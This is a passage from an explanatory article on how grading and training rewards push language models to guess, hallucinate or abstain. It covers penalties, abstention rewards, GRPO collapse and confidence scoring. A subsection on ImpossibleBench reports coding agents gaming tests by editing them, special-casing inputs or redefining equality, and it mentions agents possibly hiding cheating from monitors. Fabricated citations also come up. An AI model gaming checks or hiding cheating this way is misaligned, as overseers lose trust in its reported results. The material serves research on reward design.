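|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −4 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 0.06 |

The last agent's reward is nearly win-only, and Jiang and colleagues expected a higher β to make an agent more risk-seeking. But they didn't compare how the five agents played. They measured the variety of play across the group and used its strongest member in matches against other methods. Playing all five against the same opponents, and counting the lives each won and lost, would test whether a lower value for the safe result produces more gambling.

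## Language models graded only on right answers

When a language model answers a factual question, a correct answer is a win, a confident error is a loss, and "I don't know" is a draw, the safe outcome in between. Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Abstentions and errors both score zero, so the draw value is 0.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average. The break-even value of a draw, which here means abstaining, is therefore also p. If abstaining earns nothing, any guess with a chance above zero is better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, while "I don't know" never scores.

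Accuracy-only grading still favours a guess this poor, even though such a guess fails almost every time and so isn't really a high-variance strategy. Results vary most when the model has about an even chance of being right.

### Errors from pretraining

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. The best-known account of hallucination as an incentive problem is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), revised and published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text, creates the errors, and that grading then helps preserve them.

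The first half of the argument compares writing a valid answer with the easier job of recognising one. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers. Half of the classifier's test cases are valid answers, and half are wrong answers picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

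model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid answers, and δ is the difference between how often the model's own answers clear the cut-off and how often the training answers do. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

For a birthday that never appears in the training data, E is 364 and V is 1. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half of its test cases. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as random guessing.

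Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The bound uses facts seen once because their number is a standard estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. Country capitals appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

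Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it would be useless at predicting text. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but it hasn't fully done so, and that needs an explanation.

### How tests keep the errors

Developers use test scores to choose their data, training methods and final models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench marks answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a bluff could still score higher than an abstention.

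Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a separate hallucination test won't solve the problem, because a model that abstains more will still lose points on all the other tests. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

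For every hundred questions, o4-mini abstains 51 fewer times than gpt-5-thinking-mini, gets two more right and gets 49 more wrong. It ranks higher on accuracy, but if wrong answers score zero, gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks higher once an abstention scores more than 2/51, or about 4%, of the points for a correct answer.

These are different models, so guessing may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner test, Kalai and colleagues gave the newer model the same questions and told it to make its best guess. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. The newer model still overtook o4-mini, which answered 20.6% of the questions correctly without the instruction and 20.2% with it.

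### Putting the scoring in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state how the grader will score right answers, abstentions and errors. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load could be dangerous. If the question states the penalty for an error, the model can adjust how readily it guesses, as students do in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. For example, a rubric that gives 75% credit for abstaining makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

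In a case study, they gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four models, with and without a simple check against hallucination. With the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The published scores imply these approximate results when the questions don't mention scoring:

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
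|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about a third of Claude's errors and two-thirds of the other models'. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under an open rubric that deducted a point for each error, the check improved all four scores.

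With one point off per error, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty changed how the model answered and raised its score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. The check also helped under an open rubric with no penalty, but that test used a different version, which picked the better of two answers and never abstained.

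The models didn't adjust enough when errors carried heavy penalties. With a stated penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

### Training on right answers

OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scoring as a training reward, using two small open models and factual questions. One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the mean and spread of its group, so these rewards have the same effect as 1 and 0. An abstention and an error in the same group get the same push, as a draw and a loss do in win-only chess.

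The table shows results on CRAG, the benchmark that supplied the training questions. In half of the tests, the model also received retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

| Model | Right: before, after | Wrong: before, after | Abstained: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1%, 42.8% | 44.5%, 57.2% | 15.4%, 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 48.8%, 60.3% | 43.5%, 39.5% | 7.7%, 0.2% |
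| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.6%, 35.3% | 48.1%, 64.5% | 21.3%, 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with documents | 49.0%, 53.7% | 38.4%, 45.3% | 12.6%, 1.0% |

In all four cases, the models almost stopped abstaining. Errors rose in three of them, but Llama with documents made fewer, presumably because it had learned to use the documents better. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model trained this way was wrong nearly every time. A model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, so training on easier questions, where guesses sometimes succeeded, had probably given it a general habit of answering.

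Models can also stop abstaining without a win-only reward. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama to imitate correct answers, with no reward, it stopped abstaining and got 71.1% of the CRAG questions wrong without documents. But when they used the same reinforcement learning with a ternary reward, which scores abstentions separately from errors, the models kept abstaining. This comparison is good evidence that the scoring mattered.

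### Error rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark introduced by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A version from October 2026 drops questions that had become too easy, yet the leading models do much better. The scores on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* imply these approximate rates:

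| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the page, and Carbon has the highest net score. If partly right answers count as abstentions, Carbon is better whenever an abstention is worth more than about 0.35 of a right answer.

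Hallucination rates depend on what the tester divides by. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all answers that weren't fully right, including abstentions. This gives 11% for Carbon and about 69% for Fable 5.1, although Fable gets only 22% of all questions wrong. On the same measure, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI's own figure for Astra was 4.2% in an early version of its launch post and 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

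Astra's accuracy rose by four points while its hallucination rate fell, so a better model can improve on both. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score. Developers can evidently reduce guessing even while accuracy-only tests remain common. They may also have more reason to, since Artificial Analysis has added AA-Omniscience to its main index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* noted that high hallucination rates often pulled down the most accurate models at the time of that change.

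### Coding agents that must pass the tests

A coding agent that gets credit only when its program passes a set of tests likewise gets none for honestly reporting failure. But it can also get credit by making the tests pass without doing the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do this by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. "One-off" tasks change a single expected value, for example from the correct 2 to 3, while "conflicting" tasks add a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

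On tasks based on SWE-bench, which involves real software with many files, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49%. Models cheated less on simpler, single-file tasks from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests, some wrote special code for the tested inputs, and others redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. These are all 2025 models, so newer ones may behave differently.

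On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. A similar change in instructions had a smaller effect on the SWE-bench tasks, lowering the rate from 66% to 54%.

In those experiments, agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and could not end the run themselves. After each failed submission, they received a report of which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let agents flag the task for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

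The experiment shows that some agents will choose a safe outcome once they have a clear way to do so. It doesn't test the effect of a higher draw value, because flagging earned the agents no points. It also doesn't show that pass-only rewards taught them to cheat, because the researchers didn't train the models.

### Cheating is not a fair bet

Even a grader that looks only at accuracy gives no credit for a wrong birthday, whereas successful cheating gets full credit for something the designer considers a failure. Honest work never passes an impossible task, so an agent loses no chance of an honest win by cheating. If the trick is reliable, cheating also carries little risk of a low score. It can both raise the average reward and reduce the variance, so even a learner that avoids variance may choose it.

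Rewarding honest reports is a harder way to discourage cheating when cheats are likely to pass. If a cheat passes with probability q, the reward for an honest report has to be greater than q. When q is close to 1, that is almost as much as the reward for a real solution, so the agent has little reason to attempt difficult work.

Catching cheating lowers the reward an honest report needs to beat it. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks and 42–65% on the harder SWE-bench tasks. If a trick always fools the tests but earns nothing when a monitor catches it, an honest report would have to earn more than 0.11–0.14 of the reward for a full pass on LiveCodeBench and 0.35–0.58 on SWE-bench. These figures assume that the agent doesn't learn to hide its cheating from the monitor.

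### Incentive or inability?

Even a well-designed reward can't make a model abstain at the right moments if the model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong. The four models' negative scores under heavy penalties suggest that this happens in practice. OpenAI argues, however, that recognizing one's limits can take less ability than knowing the answers. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily say so, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example also suggests that knowing when to abstain is hardest for models with partial knowledge.

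Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two causes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and published the predictions and methods before querying any model. The study put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models, from newly pretrained "base" models to fully trained ones. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that don't exist.

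A model is unlikely to recall an obscure source or a non-existent one, so being unable to recall the source should, by itself, produce similar behaviour on both. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewarded fabrication, fabrication would rise most steeply on questions with obscure sources. The estimated share of answers to those questions with a fake citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after all the later training. But fabrication rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources, so the prediction failed. It failed again when three more models were added.

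Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in models with later training. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect. In the base models, asking for citations reduced fabrication from 9% to under 1%, but that is weak evidence of honesty because they seldom cited anything.

Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". A grader that counts citations without checking them would reward invented sources, but a model might also invent them to follow a user's request for sources. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating example answers, before any reward-based training. Wei and colleagues' models also stopped abstaining after this kind of training. Naboulsi says that proving the reward responsible would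 require changing it during training, which Wei and colleagues did for short factual answers but not for citations.

The problem may also be fading. Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references. Naboulsi tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so both findings can be true.

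## Paying language models to abstain

If a language model earns nothing for abstaining and loses nothing for errors, it has an incentive to guess even when it is unlikely to be right. A designer can change this by penalising errors, rewarding abstentions or both. The sizes of the rewards and penalties determine how likely an answer must be to be correct before giving it is better than abstaining.

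### The answer threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and an error costs λ. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering. This is more than a when

p > (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and abstaining earns 0, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being correct is above a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, and a penalty of 4.5 gives 4.5/5.5, or about 82%.

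The threshold equals the draw value. On a scale where an error is worth 0 and a correct answer 1, an abstention is worth (a + λ)/(1 + λ). When a = 0 and the penalty λ is 1, an abstention is worth half a correct answer, like a draw in tournament chess.

Rewarding abstentions, like penalising errors, raises the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that adding a reward *a* for abstaining is equivalent to raising the error penalty from λ to (λ + *a*)/(1 − *a*). If the penalty is 1, an abstention reward of 0.3 is equivalent to raising it to about 1.86, and the threshold rises from 50% to 65%.

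### Training with three rewards

Wei and colleagues, whose models almost stopped abstaining under a win-only reward, also trained them with a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. These are the results on the CRAG benchmark:

| Model | Right: before, after | Wrong: before, after | Abstained: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1%, 38.7% | 44.5%, 16.3% | 15.4%, 45.0% |
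| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 48.8%, 56.6% | 43.5%, 19.4% | 7.7%, 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.6%, 24.9% | 48.1%, 8.7% | 21.3%, 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with documents | 49.0%, 50.4% | 38.4%, 17.3% | 12.6%, 32.3% |

Errors fell by more than half in every case. Without documents, the win-only version of Llama gave 45 more answers per hundred questions than the ternary version, and only about one in eleven of those extra answers was right.

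Mohamadi, Wang and Li's *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers, a method it calls Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve.

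They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition math questions. A penalty of 1 cut errors from 11.4% to 6.25% and reduced correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

The penalty had a large effect on abstention only when each penalty had its own model. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on several penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. Stating a penalty had even less effect on models without such training. Eleven leading models from 2025 typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt set the penalty for an error at 100.

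Mohamadi and colleagues combined models trained with different penalties by sending each MATH problem to the most cautious model first and passing it to a bolder one after each abstention. This solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% when taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty.

### Models that abstain on everything

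With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model abstained on every puzzle and so earned a reward of 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20, because more than 99% of the answers it gave were right. That model had nearly stopped answering too, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles at about step 80 of training, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%.

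In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, keeping the penalty at 1 and varying the reward for abstaining. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% right and Qwen3-4B got 67.5%.

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
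| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumps when the threshold rises above its average accuracy, while Qwen's average accuracy is above every threshold in the table. A model should abstain more as the threshold rises but still answer the questions it is good at. When abstaining earned 0, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right, which is above the 65% threshold. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the 70% figure is imprecise.

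The ternary reward that worked for Wei and colleagues can also fail this way. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because every attempt earned the same reward. Larger batches avoided total abstention, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

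Gao and colleagues attribute the model's shift towards abstaining to groups of attempts that contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer. In such a group, any abstention scores above the group average, so the update makes abstaining more likely. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affected abstention, and they made the model abstain more before it had learned to answer better.

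### How reward rises while answers disappear

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a more general explanation, which also covers a safeguard that many developers rely on. Suppose a model answers a question with probability P and is right a share q of the time when it does. With an abstention worth 0, answering earns an average of

m = (1 + λ)q − λ,

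so the expected reward is P × m. The model sets P through an internal number v, with P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). A change in v has most effect on P when P is near a half and very little when P is near 0 or 1. The reward therefore pushes v by

P(1 − P) × m.

Training usually adds a second force to keep the model close to its original behaviour. It subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. One might expect this pull to strengthen as the model drifts away from its original habit of answering. But Che and colleagues show that it equals

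P(1 − P) × β(v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the original value of v. Both forces contain the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model stops answering, the incentive to answer and the pull back towards the original model fade together.

This would do little harm if every question had its own v. With a small β, the model would then settle on answering where m is positive and abstaining where it is negative. But in a real model, the same parameters affect every question. Suppose the penalty for an error is 4.5, and the model is 90% accurate on the easy half of the questions and 20% accurate on the hard half. Answering gains an average of 0.45 on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one.

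The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.225. A model that starts by answering everything averages −1.475. It can improve quickly by answering *all* questions less often, because the saving on the hard ones far exceeds the loss on the easy ones. If it answers both kinds equally often, its reward rises as follows:

| Chance of answering | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | −1.475 |
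| 10% | −0.148 |
| 1% | −0.015 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 |

Someone watching only the training reward sees steady improvement. By the time the model could benefit from telling the two kinds of question apart, it answers so rarely that the easy questions hardly affect its training. The decline in P also slows. Each step lowers v by an amount proportional to P, and P then falls in proportion to both that change and P itself, so it shrinks at a rate of about P². The remaining loss then falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time.

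The collapse in Che and colleagues' model needs three main conditions:

- Answering every question loses on average, so average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- All questions share the same parameters for deciding whether to answer, and the internal signal that separates good questions from bad ones has a limited range.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse. In the example, cutting the penalty to 1 would be enough, because the average accuracy of 55% would then exceed the threshold.

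In theory, the collapse isn't permanent. The model slowly learns to tell the two kinds of question apart and eventually answers the easy ones again, but this can take far longer than any normal training run. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model hardly helps at ordinary settings. With β at 0.01, the penalty balances the incentive to abstain only when the model answers about once in ten trillion attempts. A KL divergence measured in the opposite direction would keep pushing the model back towards answering, but standard training doesn't use it.

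### Tests on real models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, mixed so that answering all of them would be a losing strategy. The model's first word had to signal whether it would answer or refuse, so the researchers could measure exactly how likely it was to answer. They tracked 500 questions, kept out of training, that the model usually got right.

Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering these questions fell from almost 100% to less than 1%. After 8,000 steps it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so training hadn't erased the answers. All three runs gave the same result.

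In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong and changed nothing else. The median chance of answering stayed at almost 100%, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones in the main run. By the end of the main run, the reward was no longer changing the model's behavior, and the pull back towards the original model was almost zero.

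A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, although the original model already abstained on about half the questions it could answer. It answered almost no questions for roughly 6,000 steps, then began answering again between steps 6,300 and 7,900, as the theory predicts. The median chance of answering returned to almost 100%, but the average reached only 65%, so the model still refused many questions it could have answered.

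These experiments used one family of models, and the researchers built the question mixtures to meet the first condition. Nobody has tested the theory on models that can refuse in their own words. Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH results show that the first condition doesn't always lead to collapse. With a penalty of 10, a model needs 91% accuracy for answering to be better than abstaining. The model trained without a penalty reached about 89%, but the model trained with that penalty still answered about two-thirds of the problems.

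### How group normalization erases the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem because it subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose the model abstains in seven of a group's eight attempts, and the penalty for an error is 4.5.

| The one answer | Reward | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
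| Right | 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Wrong | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |

The division removes the difference in size, so with G attempts in the group, the lone answer gets √(G − 1) if right and −√(G − 1) if wrong, whatever penalty the designer chose. Its average push is proportional to 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 1/2. So when answers are rare, the model learns a threshold of 50% instead of the intended 82%.

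For example, if the model is right 70% of the time, answering loses 0.65 on average under a penalty of 4.5, but the normalized update still makes answering more likely. Once several attempts in each group contain answers, the size of the penalty matters again and the update makes answering less likely. For questions between the two thresholds, these opposing effects can leave the model answering about once per group, so the group size determines how often it abstains. Che and colleagues used graded answers from a real model to confirm that the size of the penalty makes no difference when answers are rare.

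Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the spread keeps the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. A method of this kind still collapsed in the 1.5B tests. Some training systems throw away groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and sample new ones. That makes each training step more effective, but the model still collapses after the same number of attempts.

Wei and colleagues' success is compatible with this account. Their penalty was 1, so the intended threshold was already 1/2 and normalization couldn't change it. Che and colleagues add that the training questions may not have met the first condition, particularly when the model had documents to consult. The results before training partly support this. On CRAG, both models gave more correct answers than wrong ones when they had documents, but more wrong answers when they didn't.

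### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Gao and colleagues' solution, KARL, changes the reward depending on whether any attempt in the group is right. If one is, correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and errors −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a win-only reward, so the model learns to answer before the pressure to abstain becomes strong. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

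| Model and training, on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

With KARL, the models gave more right answers than with the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, KARL scores higher than the ternary reward for Llama (26.0 points to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). KARL scores higher for both models on a reliability measure that Gao and colleagues take from earlier research and that also penalises frequent abstention.

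The extra errors are expected, because KARL treats a question as answerable after a single lucky guess. When the model makes eight attempts at a question and seven of them give answers, answering on the remaining one earns more reward than abstaining once the model is right about 20% of the time. KARL therefore avoids excessive abstention partly by using a much lower threshold for answering.

The model also has to keep abstaining on some questions during the first stage. When Gao and colleagues used the win-only reward for all questions in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same problem in mathematics, where Granite abstained on only 0.03% of questions before training and didn't learn to abstain more from rewards alone.

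Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make a smaller adjustment. They train with the ternary reward but add 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for each abstention, where p̂ is the share of answers in the group that are right. Abstentions therefore gain 0.5 when a quarter of the answers are right and lose 0.5 when three quarters are. They add this term after normalization because changing the reward itself would alter the group's average and spread, which would weaken the training signal for correct answers on hard questions.

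TIAR improved only modestly on the ternary reward. It had a better score for abstaining at the right times on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy, and each result comes from a single training run. TIAR also gives the largest bonus to abstentions in groups with no correct answers. Gao and colleagues blame these groups for the collapse, so TIAR may not protect against it.

### Asking for confidence instead

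Che and colleagues propose taking the choice to abstain out of training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence. The user then sets a threshold and treats any answer with lower confidence as an abstention.

To encourage honest reports, training uses a proper scoring rule, one under which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. (It is strictly proper if no other report does as well.) The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a report by (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected penalty is

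q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when c equals q. A model that is right 70% of the time expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. The push on the report is 2(q − c), which shrinks only as the report becomes accurate. Because the model always answers, its chance of answering no longer affects how fast it learns.

The Brier score alone is a bad training reward, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. If the reward also adds α for each correct answer, a model that gives its best answer and reports its true probability q of being right has an expected reward of αq − q(1 − q), while the wrong answer with zero confidence still gets 0. If α is at least 1, the best answer has the higher expected reward whenever q is above 0. If α is 1/2, the wrong answer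 does better whenever q is between 0 and 1/2.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed both failures in training. They had Qwen2.5-3B answer questions about supplied documents, and removed some of the documents to make the questions harder. Every reward in the table except the one in the last row gives 1 for a correct answer.

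| Reward | Right on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty changes incentives in the same way as setting α to 1/2. Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions. The doubled penalty drove accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but did no visible harm on an easier set, so a flawed reward doesn't always produce this behaviour.

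Che and colleagues set α to 2 and trained the same 1.5B model on the same mixture that had previously led it to stop answering. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which the model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A single 7B run reached 94% accuracy, with 98% of questions passing. The researchers used a simple trained predictor to read confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a model would state its confidence equally well in words.

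Tan and colleagues show that reporting 70% confidence amounts to choosing to answer under every penalty whose answer threshold is below 70% and to abstain under the rest. The correctness-minus-Brier reward averages over all those choices, so a single model can serve users with different penalties, though it may not serve each of them best. Whenever errors carried a penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues' separately trained models scored higher on MATH than a model that stated its confidence.

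### Learning to solve first

Chen and Li also postpone abstention until after training, but they don't train the model to report its confidence. They use mathematics problems and strictly limit how much text the model can produce. A model can then avoid a penalty for errors by reaching that limit before it answers.

A simplified version of their argument shows how this can stop a model from improving. Suppose the model loses 1 point for each error and is right on 20% of the problems it attempts. It can learn to solve more problems only by attempting them, but each attempt lowers its score on average, so it also learns to attempt fewer. In one example, a model that starts by attempting half the problems improves quickly enough to recover. A model that starts by attempting a quarter of them eventually stops attempting any, and its accuracy stays at about 31%.

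Chen and Li therefore train with a win-only reward, then freeze the model and decide which answers to submit. They measure doubt by averaging the surprise of the least expected tenth of the words, or parts of words, in the model's final answer and explanation. They then choose a cutoff using problems with known solutions. With 300 such problems and a target of 6.5%, they pick the loosest cutoff that lets through at most 18 wrong answers. This method, conformal risk control, keeps the expected share of problems with a wrong submission below the target if new problems come from the same source.

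One study compared four training rewards for Qwen3-8B and then applied the same kind of cutoff to each resulting model. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Training reward | DAPO: right, wrong without cutoff | DAPO: net score with cutoff | Omni-MATH: right, wrong without cutoff | Omni-MATH: net score with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-only | 41.4%, 18.9% | 26.8 | 29.3%, 30.3% | 10.8 |
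| Errors cost 0.25 | 33.8%, 15.6% | 21.8 | 23.0%, 29.0% | 7.0 |
| Errors cost 1 | 29.4%, 10.2% | 19.6 | 25.0%, 19.7% | 8.3 |
| Errors cost 1, with an option to abstain | 33.4%, 18.2% | 21.2 | 20.0%, 21.0% | 8.3 |

On the DAPO problems, a penalty of 1 raised the share of attempts that ran out of space from 36% to 58%. Win-only training produced more correct answers to choose from, and the cutoff removed many of the wrong answers. The advantage of win-only training is clearer on DAPO than on Omni-MATH, where some of the differences could be chance, and each penalty had only one training run. But with twice as much space on Omni-MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 1 kept 4 percentage points more correct answers after the cutoff than the win-only model.

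The target limits wrong submissions as a share of all problems, so the share of submitted answers that are wrong can be higher. On Omni-MATH, the win-only model with its cutoff answered 16.7% of the problems correctly and 5.8% incorrectly, so about a quarter of its submissions were wrong. A cutoff may also fail on a new source of problems. One chosen on DAPO for a 4B model let through every completed answer on Omni-MATH, and the model submitted wrong answers to nearly 10% of the problems.

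## Reward designs that give safe outcomes a value

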